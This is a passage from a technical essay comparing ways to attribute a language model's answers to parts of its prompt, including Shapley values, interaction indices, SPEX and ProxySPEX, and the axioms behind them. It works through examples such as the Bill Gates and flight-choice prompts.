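| "5 hours" | 0.25 | −0.20 | −1.94 |
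| "$350" | −0.25 | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" | 0.06 | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "B." | −4.94 | −1.30 | −2.00 |

All four prices and times have large effects in the expected direction in the full prompt, so the 11.2% does not mean that the model hardly uses them. For instance, the high price of flight B favours A by 1.50 there, but its Shapley value is slightly negative. With 49 parts, the effect in the full prompt makes up only 1/49 of the average. Most of the rest comes from prompts full of underscores, where a price on its own means little. In ten other versions of the question, one flight was clearly better, and all four models that Mohammadi tested chose that flight with a probability above 0.9.

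Mohammadi recognises this limit and reports all three numbers for each part. A Shapley value near zero can mean a part never matters, or that it pushes the answer in opposite directions depending on the rest of the text. For example, putting the two flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it was the last of ten. The edit's Shapley value was −0.08.

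Shapley values also depend on how we divide the prompt into parts. If we treat sentences #2 and #3 of the Bill Gates prompt as one part, that part and #1 are each sufficient alone, so each has a Shapley value of 0.500. The Shapley value of #1 therefore rises from 0.407 to 0.500, while its isolation score stays at 1.000 and its TIE at 0.000. Kumar and colleagues show a similar effect in data with a duplicated feature, where the scores depend on whether the duplicate counts as a separate player.

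In Mohammadi's tests of Qwen 3.8 27B on 16 flight questions, the median share of credit for prices and times was 19.1% with 49 separate parts. It rose to 40.8% when each price or time formed one part with the words around it, and to 64.7% when all the other words formed a single part.

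## Shapley-based scores for pairs and larger groups

The AND and OR prompts have the same Shapley values because one number per sentence cannot show how two sentences work together. An interaction index also scores pairs, and sometimes larger groups, up to a size *k* that the experimenter chooses. A pair's score, like its dividend, is negative for redundancy and positive for synergy. If the prompt has only two sentences, the score equals the dividend. With three or more sentences, a pair also takes part in the joint effects of larger groups, and the indices differ in how much of those effects they credit to the pair.

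### Two indices on the three sentences

The Shapley interaction index (SII) treats a group as if it were one part. Guillermo Owen proposed it for pairs in 1972, and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999. Suppose a group *S* has *s* members and belongs to a larger group *T* with *t* members. Counting *S* as one part leaves *t* − *s* + 1 parts in *T*, and they share its dividend equally:

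SII(*S*) = Σ *d*(*T*) / (*t* − *s* + 1), over all *T* that contain *S*

For a single part, the formula gives the Shapley value. For a pair of sentences in the Bill Gates prompt, it adds half of the triple's dividend to the pair's own dividend, so the score of #1 and #2 is −0.987 + 0.558/2 = −0.708.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed an alternative. The Shapley–Taylor index gives every group smaller than *k* its own dividend and nothing else. Groups of size *k* also share the dividends of all the larger groups:

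- if *s* < *k*, the score is *d*(*S*)
- if *s* = *k*, the score is Σ *d*(*T*) / C(*t*, *k*), over all *T* that contain *S*

Here C(*t*, *k*) is the number of groups of size *k* inside *T*. A triple contains three pairs, so with *k* = 2 each pair gets a third of the triple's dividend. The pair of #1 and #2 therefore scores −0.987 + 0.558/3 = −0.801. With *k* = 1, the formula gives the Shapley value.

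| Sentences | Dividend | SII | Shapley–Taylor, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | 1.000 | 0.407 | 1.000 |
| #2 | 0.987 | 0.400 | 0.987 |
| #3 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.571 |
| #1 and #2 | −0.987 | −0.708 | −0.801 |
| #1 and #3 | −0.571 | −0.292 | −0.385 |
| #2 and #3 | −0.558 | −0.279 | −0.372 |
| all three | 0.558 | 0.558 | no score |
| Sum | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 |

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld define both indices but compute only the SII. In their table, the pairs with nearly equal scores are #1, #3 (−0.292) and #2, #3 (−0.279), because #1 and #2 overlap with #3 to almost the same extent. Their text instead says that the SII gives nearly equal importance to #1, #2 and #2, #3, but the table lists #1, #2 at −0.708.

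### How the third sentence changes a pair's score

Two sentences may overlap heavily in one version of the prompt and not at all in another. To measure their interaction in a given version, we calculate the pair's dividend with that version as the baseline. If #3 is already in the prompt, adding #1 corrects the answers to 33 questions, adding #2 corrects the same 33, and adding both corrects only those 33. The interaction is 33 − 33 − 33 = −33 questions. Without #3, the interaction is the pair's ordinary dividend, −76.

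| Pair | Interaction without the third sentence | Interaction with it | SII | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 and #2 | −76 | −33 | −54.5 | −61.7 |
| #1 and #3 | −44 | −1 | −22.5 | −29.7 |
| #2 and #3 | −43 | 0 | −21.5 | −28.7 |

All numbers are in questions out of 77. The SII averages the pair's interactions with and without the third sentence, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives twice as much weight to the one without it. Both sets of weights come from adding the sentences in random order. The SII adds the pair as a unit, so the third sentence comes before the pair in half of the orders. The Shapley–Taylor index adds all three sentences separately, so the third comes before both members of the pair in only a third of the orders. Shapley–Taylor pair scores therefore depend more than SII scores on prompts close to the baseline.

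The SII also measures how much one sentence's Shapley value changes when the other is always in the prompt instead of always left out. In a study of only #1 and #3, with #2 left out, the Shapley value of #1 is 55 questions. If #2 is always in the prompt, the value falls to half a question. The difference is −54.5 questions, or −0.708, which is the pair's score. This is probably the most useful way for someone editing a prompt to read the score.

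Pair scores also distinguish the Bill Gates prompt from its dual, which has the same three Shapley values. The SII of #1 and #2 is −0.708 in the original prompt and +0.708 in the dual. A pair's SII always changes sign between a prompt and its dual but keeps the same magnitude.

### Correct totals or Shapley values for single parts

The SII scores for the Bill Gates prompt add up to 0.279, although the three sentences raise accuracy by 1.000. The single scores are Shapley values, so they already add up to the whole gain, including every joint effect. The scores for pairs and for the triple include the joint effects again. We can still read each score as a separate measurement, but not as a share of the total gain.

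Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the SII inflates interactions. In a product of *n* inputs that each equal 1, the output is 1 only if all are present. The SII scores of the pairs add up to *n*/2, so with ten inputs they total five times the output. The Shapley–Taylor scores of the pairs add up to 1 for any *n*.

The Shapley–Taylor index satisfies efficiency (its scores add up to the total effect), but with *k* = 2 its single scores are feature isolation scores instead of Shapley values, and only the pair scores show that the sentences overlap. The results also depend on *k*. The pair of sentences #1 and #2 scores −0.801 with *k* = 2 and −0.987 with *k* = 3, while its SII is −0.708 either way.

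The interaction distribution axiom sets the Shapley–Taylor index apart mathematically. If an outcome changes only when every part in some group *T* is present, the axiom requires any smaller group inside *T* to score 0, unless it has the top size *k*. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the Shapley–Taylor index is the only one that satisfies this axiom, efficiency and three other standard axioms.

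For example, suppose a model needs three facts to answer, each in its own sentence. With *k* = 2, the axiom gives each sentence a score of 0, since no sentence helps alone. Each pair gets 1/3, although no pair helps without the third sentence. The SII gives 1/3 to each sentence, 1/2 to each pair and 1 to the triple. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the top-level scores mix pair effects with those of larger groups. A higher *k* reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer.

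They also use majority voting to argue against the SII. If any two of three sentences are enough, every pair has an SII of 0 and the triple has −2, which they consider unintuitive. But each 0 is the average of two cases. A pair's interaction is +1 without the third sentence, when both are needed, and −1 with it, when either is enough. The Shapley–Taylor score is 1/3 only because it gives the +1 twice the weight of the −1, and a reader who saw only that score would not know that the interaction changes sign.

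### Choosing scores that predict the measurements

*Faith-Shap* (2022) predicts the gain for a subset by adding up the scores of all the single parts and pairs in it. It chooses the scores that minimize a weighted sum of squared prediction errors across subsets, while requiring the prediction for the full prompt to be exact.

With *k* = 2, Faith-Shap gives the three Bill Gates sentences scores of 0.907, 0.894 and 0.478, and the pairs have the same scores as under the SII. The six scores sum to 1.000. Their predictions are 0.093 too low for each single sentence and 0.093 too high for each pair. Shapley–Taylor scores predict single sentences exactly but overestimate each pair by 0.186. Faith-Shap has half the total squared error, 0.052 compared with 0.104.

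The better fit can produce odd scores for single parts. In the prompt that needs three facts, Faith-Shap gives each sentence −1/6 and each pair 1/2. These scores add up to 1, but adding a sentence to that prompt never lowers accuracy, so a negative score is hard to explain as a contribution.

The choice of index can change which words appear important. *Faith-Shap* lists the 15 largest scores under each index for a sentence from a film review whose writer was "completely blown away". Six of the 15 Faith-Shap scores belong to single words, led by "remember" at 0.337. All 15 Shapley–Taylor scores belong to pairs, probably because that index scores each single word with every other word blanked out and assigns the effects of all larger groups to pairs. The pair "blown" and "away" scores highly under Faith-Shap (0.293), Shapley–Taylor (0.345) and the SII (0.318), so that interaction does not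 depend much on the formula.

### Interactions and grammar

In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2025), Singhvi, Misra and colleagues tested whether words that belong together in a sentence also interact inside a language model. They used random orders to estimate Shapley–Taylor scores for pairs of tokens in Wikipedia text cut to 20 tokens. The models were GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in a missing one. The outcome was the model's whole list of output values, and the score measured the overall size of the interaction across that list. A high score therefore means a strong interaction but does not show whether it is redundancy or synergy.

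Tokens interacted less when they were further apart or further from the token to be predicted. To separate grammar from position, Singhvi and colleagues compared only pairs that matched on both distances, and counted the grammatical links between the two tokens in the sentence's parse tree. In GPT-2, tokens with fewer links between them interacted more, and every statistically significant rank correlation between number of links and interaction was negative. In BERT, some of the significant correlations were negative and others positive.

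Singhvi and colleagues call the GPT-2 result a strong correlation, but the values lie between −0.05 and −0.09, so grammatical distance explains less than 1% of the variation in the rankings. The contrast between the models is also uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), used 50-token inputs and reported the opposite, with BERT relying on syntax more than GPT-2.

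The results for idioms are more convincing. In both models, two tokens from the same fixed expression interacted more than an average pair the same distance apart. The interaction was stronger for idioms such as "close call", whose meaning does not follow from the separate words, than for expressions such as "near miss", whose words keep their usual meanings. Both kinds of expression are familiar, so familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But BERT and GPT-2 are small models from 2018 and 2019, and Singhvi and colleagues caution that the details may not apply to much larger ones.

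### Searching long inputs for a few large interactions

Measuring every subset is easy for three sentences but impossible for a long document. An input with 100 parts has about 79 million groups of up to five parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) avoids checking them all by assuming that only a few interactions are large, and it can handle about 1,000 parts.

SPEX represents the model's output with Fourier coefficients, one for each group of parts. A pair's coefficient is a quarter of its interaction, averaged equally over all selections of the other parts. For #1 and #2 of the Bill Gates prompt, it is −0.708/4 = −0.177. Kang and colleagues prefer these coefficients to dividends because random variation in the measurements affects them less. Formulas convert the large coefficients into approximate Shapley values, SII scores or other indices.

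The search proceeds in three steps:

1. The experimenter runs the model on a planned set of prompts with different parts masked. The design sorts the coefficients into bins, and the results reveal only the sum in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
2. Further runs mask a shifted selection of parts. A shift reverses the sign of a coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which parts belong to its group. The pattern of signs across several shifts identifies the members, and an error-correcting code of the kind used in telecommunications recovers them even when the measurements are noisy.
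3. The algorithm refines its estimates and repeats the decoding until the results settle. It then has a short list of interactions from which it can predict the output for any selection of parts.

Kang and colleagues tested the predictions on 10,000 random selections for each input. DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, classified film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions about longer texts. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score only single parts. It also found interactions that people would recognise. For one question with 128 sentences of context, its strongest three-way interaction joined the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

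A puzzle given to GPT-4o mini shows why scoring groups of words can matter. In the puzzle, a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP assigned the largest negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

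*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang et al., 2026) reports a follow-up that tested these explanations by editing the text. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to near zero. This supports the four-word explanation, because an edit based on the SHAP scores alone would have failed. However, the follow-up covers only one prompt, and a stronger test would also replace four other words.

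SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this number by using a second regularity. In the two tasks checked, when a large group had an important Fourier coefficient, the groups left after removing one member also had important ones more than 80% of the time on average. ProxySPEX runs the model on random selections of parts and trains gradient-boosted decision trees, which are good at learning such nested patterns, to imitate the outputs. It then reads the interactions from the trees.

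Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets, with inputs of 60 to 512 parts. Its predictions were about 15 to 25% more faithful than those of LASSO, a regression that gives each part a single weight. The 20% improvement often quoted for ProxySPEX is over such single-part scores, not over SPEX. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth as many model calls. For an input of 100 parts, the budgets in the main comparison come to about 1,300 to 5,300 calls.

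Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to choose which attention heads to remove from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They worked with three groups of layers and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. For the same number of remaining heads, the model was more accurate with the ProxySPEX selection than with the LASSO selection or the best of 5,000 random selections.

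SPEX can fail if the output depends on many small interactions, and ProxySPEX does worse if large interactions occur without smaller ones inside them. The AND prompt does have these smaller effects, because each sentence helps when we average over prompts with and without the other, so its own Fourier coefficient is not 0. A harder case for ProxySPEX would be a model that answers correctly with exactly one of two sentences but fails with neither or both. Each sentence then has an average effect of 0, and only the pair has a coefficient for the trees to find.

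## The axioms and normalisation

The main theoretical argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only score that satisfies all four of these axioms: linearity, null part, symmetry and efficiency. Feature isolation and TIE satisfy the first three but not efficiency, which requires scores to add up to the total effect. The argument therefore favours the Shapley value over them only if scores should meet that requirement.

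### Four axioms, tested on the three sentences

Each axiom has a short test on the Bill Gates prompt, with scores counted in questions out of 77.

- Linearity: if the experimenter splits the questions into batches and scores each batch, a part's scores add up to its score for all the questions. In general, if one outcome is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum. To test this, put the 44 questions that #3 answers alone in one batch and the other 33 in another.
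- Null part: a part that never changes accuracy, whatever else is in the prompt, scores 0. To test this, make #1 part of the fixed text. Every version then answers all 77 questions, so #2 and #3 must score 0.
- Symmetry: two parts score the same if swapping one for the other never changes accuracy. To test this, merge #2 and #3 into one part. That part and #1 each answer all 77 questions alone, so they must score the same.
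- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total effect, which is 77 questions here.

| Axiom | What the test compares | Isolation | TIE | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | #3 summed over both batches, and #3 on all 77 | 44 and 44 | 0 and 0 | 14.8 and 14.8 |
| Null part | #2 and #3, with #1 fixed | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Symmetry | #1 and the merged part | 77 and 77 | 0 and 0 | 38.5 and 38.5 |
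| Efficiency | sum for the three sentences, and the total effect | 197 and 77 | 0 and 77 | 77 and 77 |

One prompt can show that a score breaks an axiom, but not that the score always satisfies it. For example, the isolation scores happened to add up correctly on the four-sentence prompt about Anna's and Ben's discounts. All three scores pass the tests for linearity, null part and symmetry on any prompt because each averages the gains from adding a part to some version of the prompt. Gains add up across batches, the gains of a null part are all 0, and interchangeable parts have the same gains.

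Linearity also justifies averaging the scores over 77 questions, as Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld did in the original experiment. Averaging linear scores gives the same result as scoring the average accuracies.

The null part axiom requires a score of 0 for a part that never matters, but a part can score 0 and still matter, as TIE's three zeros show.

A natural-looking score can fail this axiom. Suppose we score each sentence by the average accuracy of all the versions that contain it, and then add a fourth sentence that never changes any answer. Half of the 16 versions contain the new sentence, and their average accuracy is 0.820, so the sentence gets a high score despite having no effect. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, use the same kind of average to show how a player can get credit for other players' contributions.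 Subtracting the average accuracy of the versions without the sentence fixes this and gives the Banzhaf value.

### Semivalues

Game theorists have a name for the family that contains all these scores. Gevaert and Saeys summarise the results, which come mainly from Robert Weber's work of 1988 and an earlier paper by Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981). Each further axiom narrows down the possible formulas:

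1. A linear score is a weighted sum of the values *v*(*S*) of all the subsets.
2. If the score also satisfies the null part axiom, the weights pair up, so that the score is a weighted sum of the part's gains.
3. The dummy axiom says that a part that adds the same amount in every context scores that amount. This makes the weights add up to 1. In the prompt about two customers, for example, each sentence always adds 0.5 and must score 0.5.
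4. Monotonicity says that no part has a negative score if adding parts never lowers accuracy. This rules out negative weights.
5. Anonymity, a stronger form of symmetry, says that relabelling the parts does not change their scores. The weight of a gain can then depend only on how many other parts are present.

A score that satisfies all of these is a semivalue. Gevaert and Saeys give the Banzhaf value as an example, but isolation and TIE fit the definition too. For three sentences, a semivalue consists of three weights, one for each place in which a sentence can arrive:

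| Score | Weight of first place | Weight of second place | Weight of last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| TIE | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Efficiency allows only one choice of weights. The dividend of all three sentences counts toward a sentence's score only when that sentence is added last. This applies to each of the three sentences, so the weight of last place must be 1/3 for the dividend to count once in total. The dividend of a pair counts toward a member's score only if the other member is already present, which is always true in last place and true half the time in second place. Each member must receive half of this dividend, so 1/3 plus half the weight of second place must equal 1/2, which makes the weight of second place 1/3. The remaining weight, for first place, is also 1/3. These are the Shapley weights.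 The same argument works for any number of parts, starting from the largest subset.

The axioms cannot help anyone choose between isolation and TIE, however, since both are semivalues and both fail efficiency.

### Why only the Shapley value satisfies all four

The standard uniqueness proof does not need monotonicity or the dummy axiom. It uses unanimity games, in which only one subset has a non-zero dividend. In the unanimity game for a subset *R* with *r* members, accuracy is 1 if the prompt contains every part in *R* and 0 otherwise, so the dividend of *R* is 1. The AND prompt is an example where *R* has two members.

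In such a game, the axioms determine every score:

1. A part outside *R* never changes accuracy, so it scores 0 by the null part axiom.
2. The parts in *R* are interchangeable, so they have equal scores by symmetry.
3. All the scores add up to 1 by efficiency, so each part in *R* scores 1/*r*.

Any table of accuracies is a sum of these games, each multiplied by the dividend of its subset. The Bill Gates prompt has seven games, with multipliers such as 1.000 for #1 alone and −0.987 for #1 and #2 together. By linearity, a part's score is the sum of *d*(*R*)/*r* over all subsets *R* that contain it, which is the Shapley value.

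If we drop efficiency, the proof stops after the second step. The members of *R* must still have equal scores, but their shared score can be any number. Isolation gives each member a score of 0 whenever *R* has two or more members, and TIE gives each a score of 1.

Uniqueness fails if any one of the four axioms is missing, because another score satisfies the remaining three:

| Score | Linearity | Null part | Symmetry | Efficiency |
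|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Isolation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| TIE | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Banzhaf value | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gains in one fixed order | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Total effect divided equally among all parts | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Isolation scores rescaled to the total effect | no | yes | yes | yes, unless they sum to 0 |

A fixed order fails symmetry because it gives all the credit for the OR prompt to whichever sentence comes first. More generally, Weber proved that a weighted average of gains (the kind of score that remains after the monotonicity step) is efficient only if it averages over orders, though some orders may count more than others. Efficiency alone therefore allows many scores, and symmetry makes all orders count equally.

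### Adding up by design or by division

"Normalisation" can mean either that a formula guarantees the scores add up to the total effect, or that the experimenter calculates the scores and then rescales them so that they do.

The dividends show which formulas guarantee the right sum. For the Bill Gates prompt, the single dividends add up to 2.558 and the pair dividends to −2.116, and the triple dividend is 0.558.

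| Score | How often each dividend counts | Sum for the three sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | singles once, others never | 2.558 |
| TIE | once for each member | 2.558 − 2 × 2.116 + 3 × 0.558 = 0.000 |
| Shapley value | once | 2.558 − 2.116 + 0.558 = 1.000 |

Rescaling multiplies each score by the total effect and divides by the sum of the scores. The isolation scores become 0.391, 0.386 and 0.223, which are close to the Shapley values of 0.407, 0.400 and 0.193. For TIE, the calculation is 0/0, which is undefined.

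Rescaled isolation and the Shapley value give similar results here because of how the sentences in this prompt overlap. On nearly every question, each sentence either is enough alone or makes no difference. If *k* sentences are each enough, both methods give each of them 1/*k* of that question's score. The results still differ, mostly because we rescaled the totals instead of each question separately.

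The two methods can also give very different scores. In the function *X*₁ + 2·*X*₂·*X*₃, which Sivill and Flach used to criticise equal shares, the isolation scores are 1, 0 and 0. Rescaling gives *X*₁ the whole output of 3, while the Shapley value gives 1 to each input. Rescaling leaves scores of 0 unchanged, so it cannot credit those parts for synergy that isolation missed.

Rescaling also breaks linearity across the two batches of questions. On the 44 questions that #3 answers alone, rescaled isolation gives #3 credit for 14.7 or 14.8 questions, depending on whether this batch includes the one question that #2 fails alone. The published table doesn't show whether it does. On the other 33 questions, #3 scores 0. But rescaling the scores for all 77 questions together gives #3 credit for 17.2, which is more than the two batches' total. Anyone who reports rescaled scores therefore has to say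 whether the rescaling came before or after averaging.

### Small sums and negative scores

Rescaling can inflate scores when their sum is close to 0, as it is for the phrases of sentence #1. With the misprint corrected, the TIE scores are 7 questions for the verb phrase and 0 for the other two phrases, while the model answers 75 questions with the full sentence. Rescaling the scores to sum to 75 credits the verb phrase with all 75 questions, more than ten times the loss measured in the experiment.

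The result is also unstable, because one changed answer would have moved more than nine questions' worth of credit. If removing the noun phrase had lost one question, the verb phrase would have received credit for 65.6 questions and the noun phrase for 9.4.

Rescaling can even reverse the sign of a score. Suppose either of two sentences alone raises accuracy from 0 to 0.8, but both together raise it only to 0.6. Removing either sentence then raises accuracy by 0.2, so each has a TIE of −0.2 and the scores sum to −0.4. To make them sum to the total effect of 0.6, we multiply them by −1.5, which gives each sentence a score of +0.3. An editor who saw only the rescaled scores might keep both sentences, although deleting one would improve the prompt.

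Efficiency by design avoids these calculations, but some scores still make no sense as percentages of the total effect. Suppose one sentence always adds 0.60 to accuracy and another always subtracts 0.50. Isolation, TIE and the Shapley value all give 0.60 and −0.50, which add up to the total effect of 0.10 but are 600% and −500% of it. If the second sentence subtracted 0.60 instead, the total effect would be 0 and the percentages would be undefined.

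One remedy is to divide by the sum of the absolute values, as Mohammadi did for the prompt about flights. The shares are then 55% and 45%, and they cannot exceed 100%. But they are shares of all the credit, positive and negative, so they do not measure how much of the improvement each sentence produced. Reporting the scores in percentage points of accuracy, with their signs, is usually clearer.

### Should scores add up to the total effect?

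Sarpong and Commey call this property "the closest the field has to a universal target". Many methods outside game theory are also designed to satisfy it, including several that trace a neural network's output back through its layers. It is a reasonable requirement for dividing 77 correct answers among three sentences, because every answer should be assigned and none should be counted twice. Neither isolation nor TIE divides the 77 answers in this way.

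Efficiency also provides a check on the arithmetic. The printed Shapley values of the three phrases add up to the accuracy of the full sentence, as efficiency requires. TIE has no fixed sum, so adding up the scores could not have revealed the misprinted TIE score for the verb phrase.

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld build this requirement into their account of mediation by describing attribution as finding a decomposition of the total effect. Their complaint that TIE lacks normalisation makes sense on that view, but many questions about prompts do not require a decomposition.

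In the AND prompt, the two TIE scores add up to twice the total effect, yet both are correct. They come from separate experiments that both start with the full prompt, and both count the same lost answers. In the OR prompt, the two feature isolation scores add up to twice the total effect, because each sentence alone produces the whole gain. Several sentences can be necessary at once, or sufficient at once, so neither kind of score has to add up to a fixed total.

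Requiring efficiency can make a score unsuitable for answering these questions. The sentences of the AND prompt are interchangeable, and so are those of the OR prompt, so any score that satisfies symmetry and efficiency must give 0.5 to each sentence in both prompts. The Shapley value fails to distinguish redundancy from synergy here because it satisfies both axioms, and any other way of averaging would have to violate one of them to avoid the problem.

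The same problem affects the choice of which parts to keep. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the four Shapley axioms do not guarantee a suitable selection of features.

Gevaert and Saeys describe an alternative to efficiency called 2-efficiency. Under this rule, if the experimenter merges two parts into one, the merged part's score must equal the sum of their separate scores. The Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that satisfies 2-efficiency.

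On the Bill Gates prompt, the Banzhaf values of #2 and #3 are 0.354 and 0.146, and the part formed by merging them scores 0.500, which is their sum. Their Shapley values add up to 0.593, but the merged part again scores 0.500. This is a reason to prefer the Banzhaf value for someone who cares most about how dividing a prompt into parts affects the scores, even though the three sentences' Banzhaf values add up to only 0.860. The division still has some effect, because merging #2 and #3 raises the Banzhaf value of #1 from 0.360 to 0.500.

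### Three principles that TIE cannot meet

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) compare a wider range of methods and favour those whose scores add up. They write a neural network's output as a Taylor expansion, a sum of terms such as *x*₁ or *x*₁²*x*₂, and group the terms by the inputs they contain. Terms with one input give that input's independent effect, and terms with two or more give the joint effect of those inputs. They prove that each group's joint effect equals its dividend. All fourteen methods divide the independent and joint effects among the inputs, but in different proportions.

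Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful method:

- Low approximation error: the method accounts for nearly all the terms of the expansion.
- No unrelated allocation: an input receives no credit for effects that do not involve it.
- Complete allocation: the shares of each effect add up to exactly that effect.

Their example is a model that recognises study rooms. Its output is 3 if the picture contains a book, plus 2 if it contains a book, a desk and a lamp. With all three objects, the output is 5.

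| Score | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| TIE (occlusion) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Occlusion replaces one input with its baseline value and measures the change in output, so it is the same as total indirect effect (TIE). The Shapley value meets all three principles. Occlusion fails only complete allocation, because it assigns the joint effect of 2 to each of the three objects.

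Complete allocation is efficiency applied to each dividend separately. If the shares of every dividend add up to that dividend, the scores add up to the total effect. The converse holds for a linear score, because efficiency must also hold in a game with a single dividend. So the comparison assumes efficiency and cannot serve as a separate argument for it.

Not everyone requires a "faithful" method to satisfy efficiency. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld's condition for faithfulness resembles only the principle of no unrelated allocation, and TIE satisfies it.

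Isolation is harder to classify, and it is not one of the fourteen methods. The closest comparison is Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it and ignores all joint effects. Deng and colleagues say Gradient×Input fails low approximation error but passes complete allocation, presumably because they count only the terms the method uses. If so, isolation would also pass complete allocation, even though its scores need not add up to the total effect.

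The principles also do not single out the Shapley value, since six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three. One is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input. It divides a term such as *x*₁²*x*₂*x*₃² according to the powers, giving 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, while the Shapley value gives 1/3 to each input. Dividing a term by its powers in this way has no obvious meaning when an input is a sentence that is either present or absent.

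Deng and colleagues also compared the principles with two existing tests. Methods that met all three principles usually predicted the effect of small changes to images of handwritten digits more accurately than the others, and they were slightly better at locating objects in photographs. This gives the principles some support as a group. But the prediction test adds up the scores of the changed pixels, so methods that count joint effects repeatedly tend to score worse on it. Deng and colleagues also warn that meeting the principles does not make a method ideal.

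### An unused feature that receives credit

The axioms describe the game, the table of values *v*(*S*), not the model itself. Gevaert and Saeys show that a score can satisfy the null part axiom and still credit a feature the model never uses.

Their model simply returns *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. Both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is σ. When a feature is missing, the method uses the model's expected output given the features that remain. For the input *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, the values are:

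| Features known | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 0 |
| *x*₂ | σ |
| both | 0 |

Knowing *x*₂ changes the expected output because it helps to predict *x*₁. So *x*₂ is not a null part in the game, and the axiom does not require it to score 0. Its Shapley value is the average of its gains, (σ + 0)/2 = σ/2. Gevaert and Saeys print −σ/2 because they calculate the score of *x*₁ by mistake, but the sign does not affect their conclusion. With a correlation of 0.8, *x*₂ scores 0.4 even though the model does not use it.

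Symmetry has the same limitation. A model that returns *x*₁ + *x*₂ is symmetric in its inputs. But if both inputs are 3 and their baselines are 0 and 1, their Shapley values are 3 and 2, because the different baselines make them unequal in the game.

Gevaert and Saeys therefore define functional axioms, which refer to the model directly. The functional null axiom says that a feature scores 0 if changing it never changes the model's output. Shapley values with conditional expectations violate this axiom, although they satisfy the ordinary one. Gevaert and Saeys do not treat this as proof of a fault, since some users want to credit a feature correlated with one the model uses. They present the functional axioms as descriptions of what a method guarantees, so users can choose the behaviour they need.

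The Bill Gates experiment avoids this problem because Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld deleted sentences and ran the model on what was left. A sentence that never affected the model's answers would have gains of 0 in every version, so it would also be a null part in the game. This would not be guaranteed if the experimenter used another language model to predict the missing sentences from the remaining ones. For example, sentence #3 contains the letters "ls", so it could help to reconstruct #1 and #2 and receive credit for their effect.

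## Whether a score matches the model's measured accuracy

Adding up to the total effect is only one way for scores to agree with measured accuracy. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld write that ArchAttribute, the isolation score for groups, "matches the model's accuracy", and they do not make this claim for the other scores. A score could match accuracy in at least four ways:

| What the scores would have to match | Which of the three scores always does | Value on the Bill Gates prompt |
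|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained by adding the part to the baseline | isolation | 1.000 for #1 |
| Accuracy lost by removing the part from the full prompt | TIE | 0.000 for #1 |
| Total effect, as the sum of all the scores | Shapley value | 1.000 |
| Gain of every subset, as the sum of its members' scores | none | varies by subset |

Isolation and TIE match accuracy by definition, and the Shapley values add up because of the efficiency property, so an experiment could contradict only the last row. That row holds when the parts have no joint effects, as in the prompt about two customers. All three scores are then equal, and they match accuracy in all four ways.

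### What happens to the other 23 questions

ArchAttribute is the accuracy with a group of sentences minus the baseline accuracy, so it equals the accuracy only if the baseline accuracy is 0. The model answered 23 of Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld's 100 questions correctly at the baseline, an accuracy of 0.23. The baseline accuracy is 0 here only because they left those 23 questions out.

They do not report how the model did on those 23 questions once the sentences were back in the prompt. If it still answered all of them correctly in every version, the results would be:

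| Sentences kept | Accuracy on the 77 | Accuracy on all 100 | Isolation score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| #1 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| #2 | 0.987 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| #3 | 0.571 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| any two, or all three | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The isolation score is now 0.23 below the accuracy in every row. Someone who mistook the 0.44 for accuracy would think the model fails most questions with #3 alone, when it gets two thirds of them right. Adding the baseline to the score gives the right accuracy, so dropping questions to make the two comparable was unnecessary.

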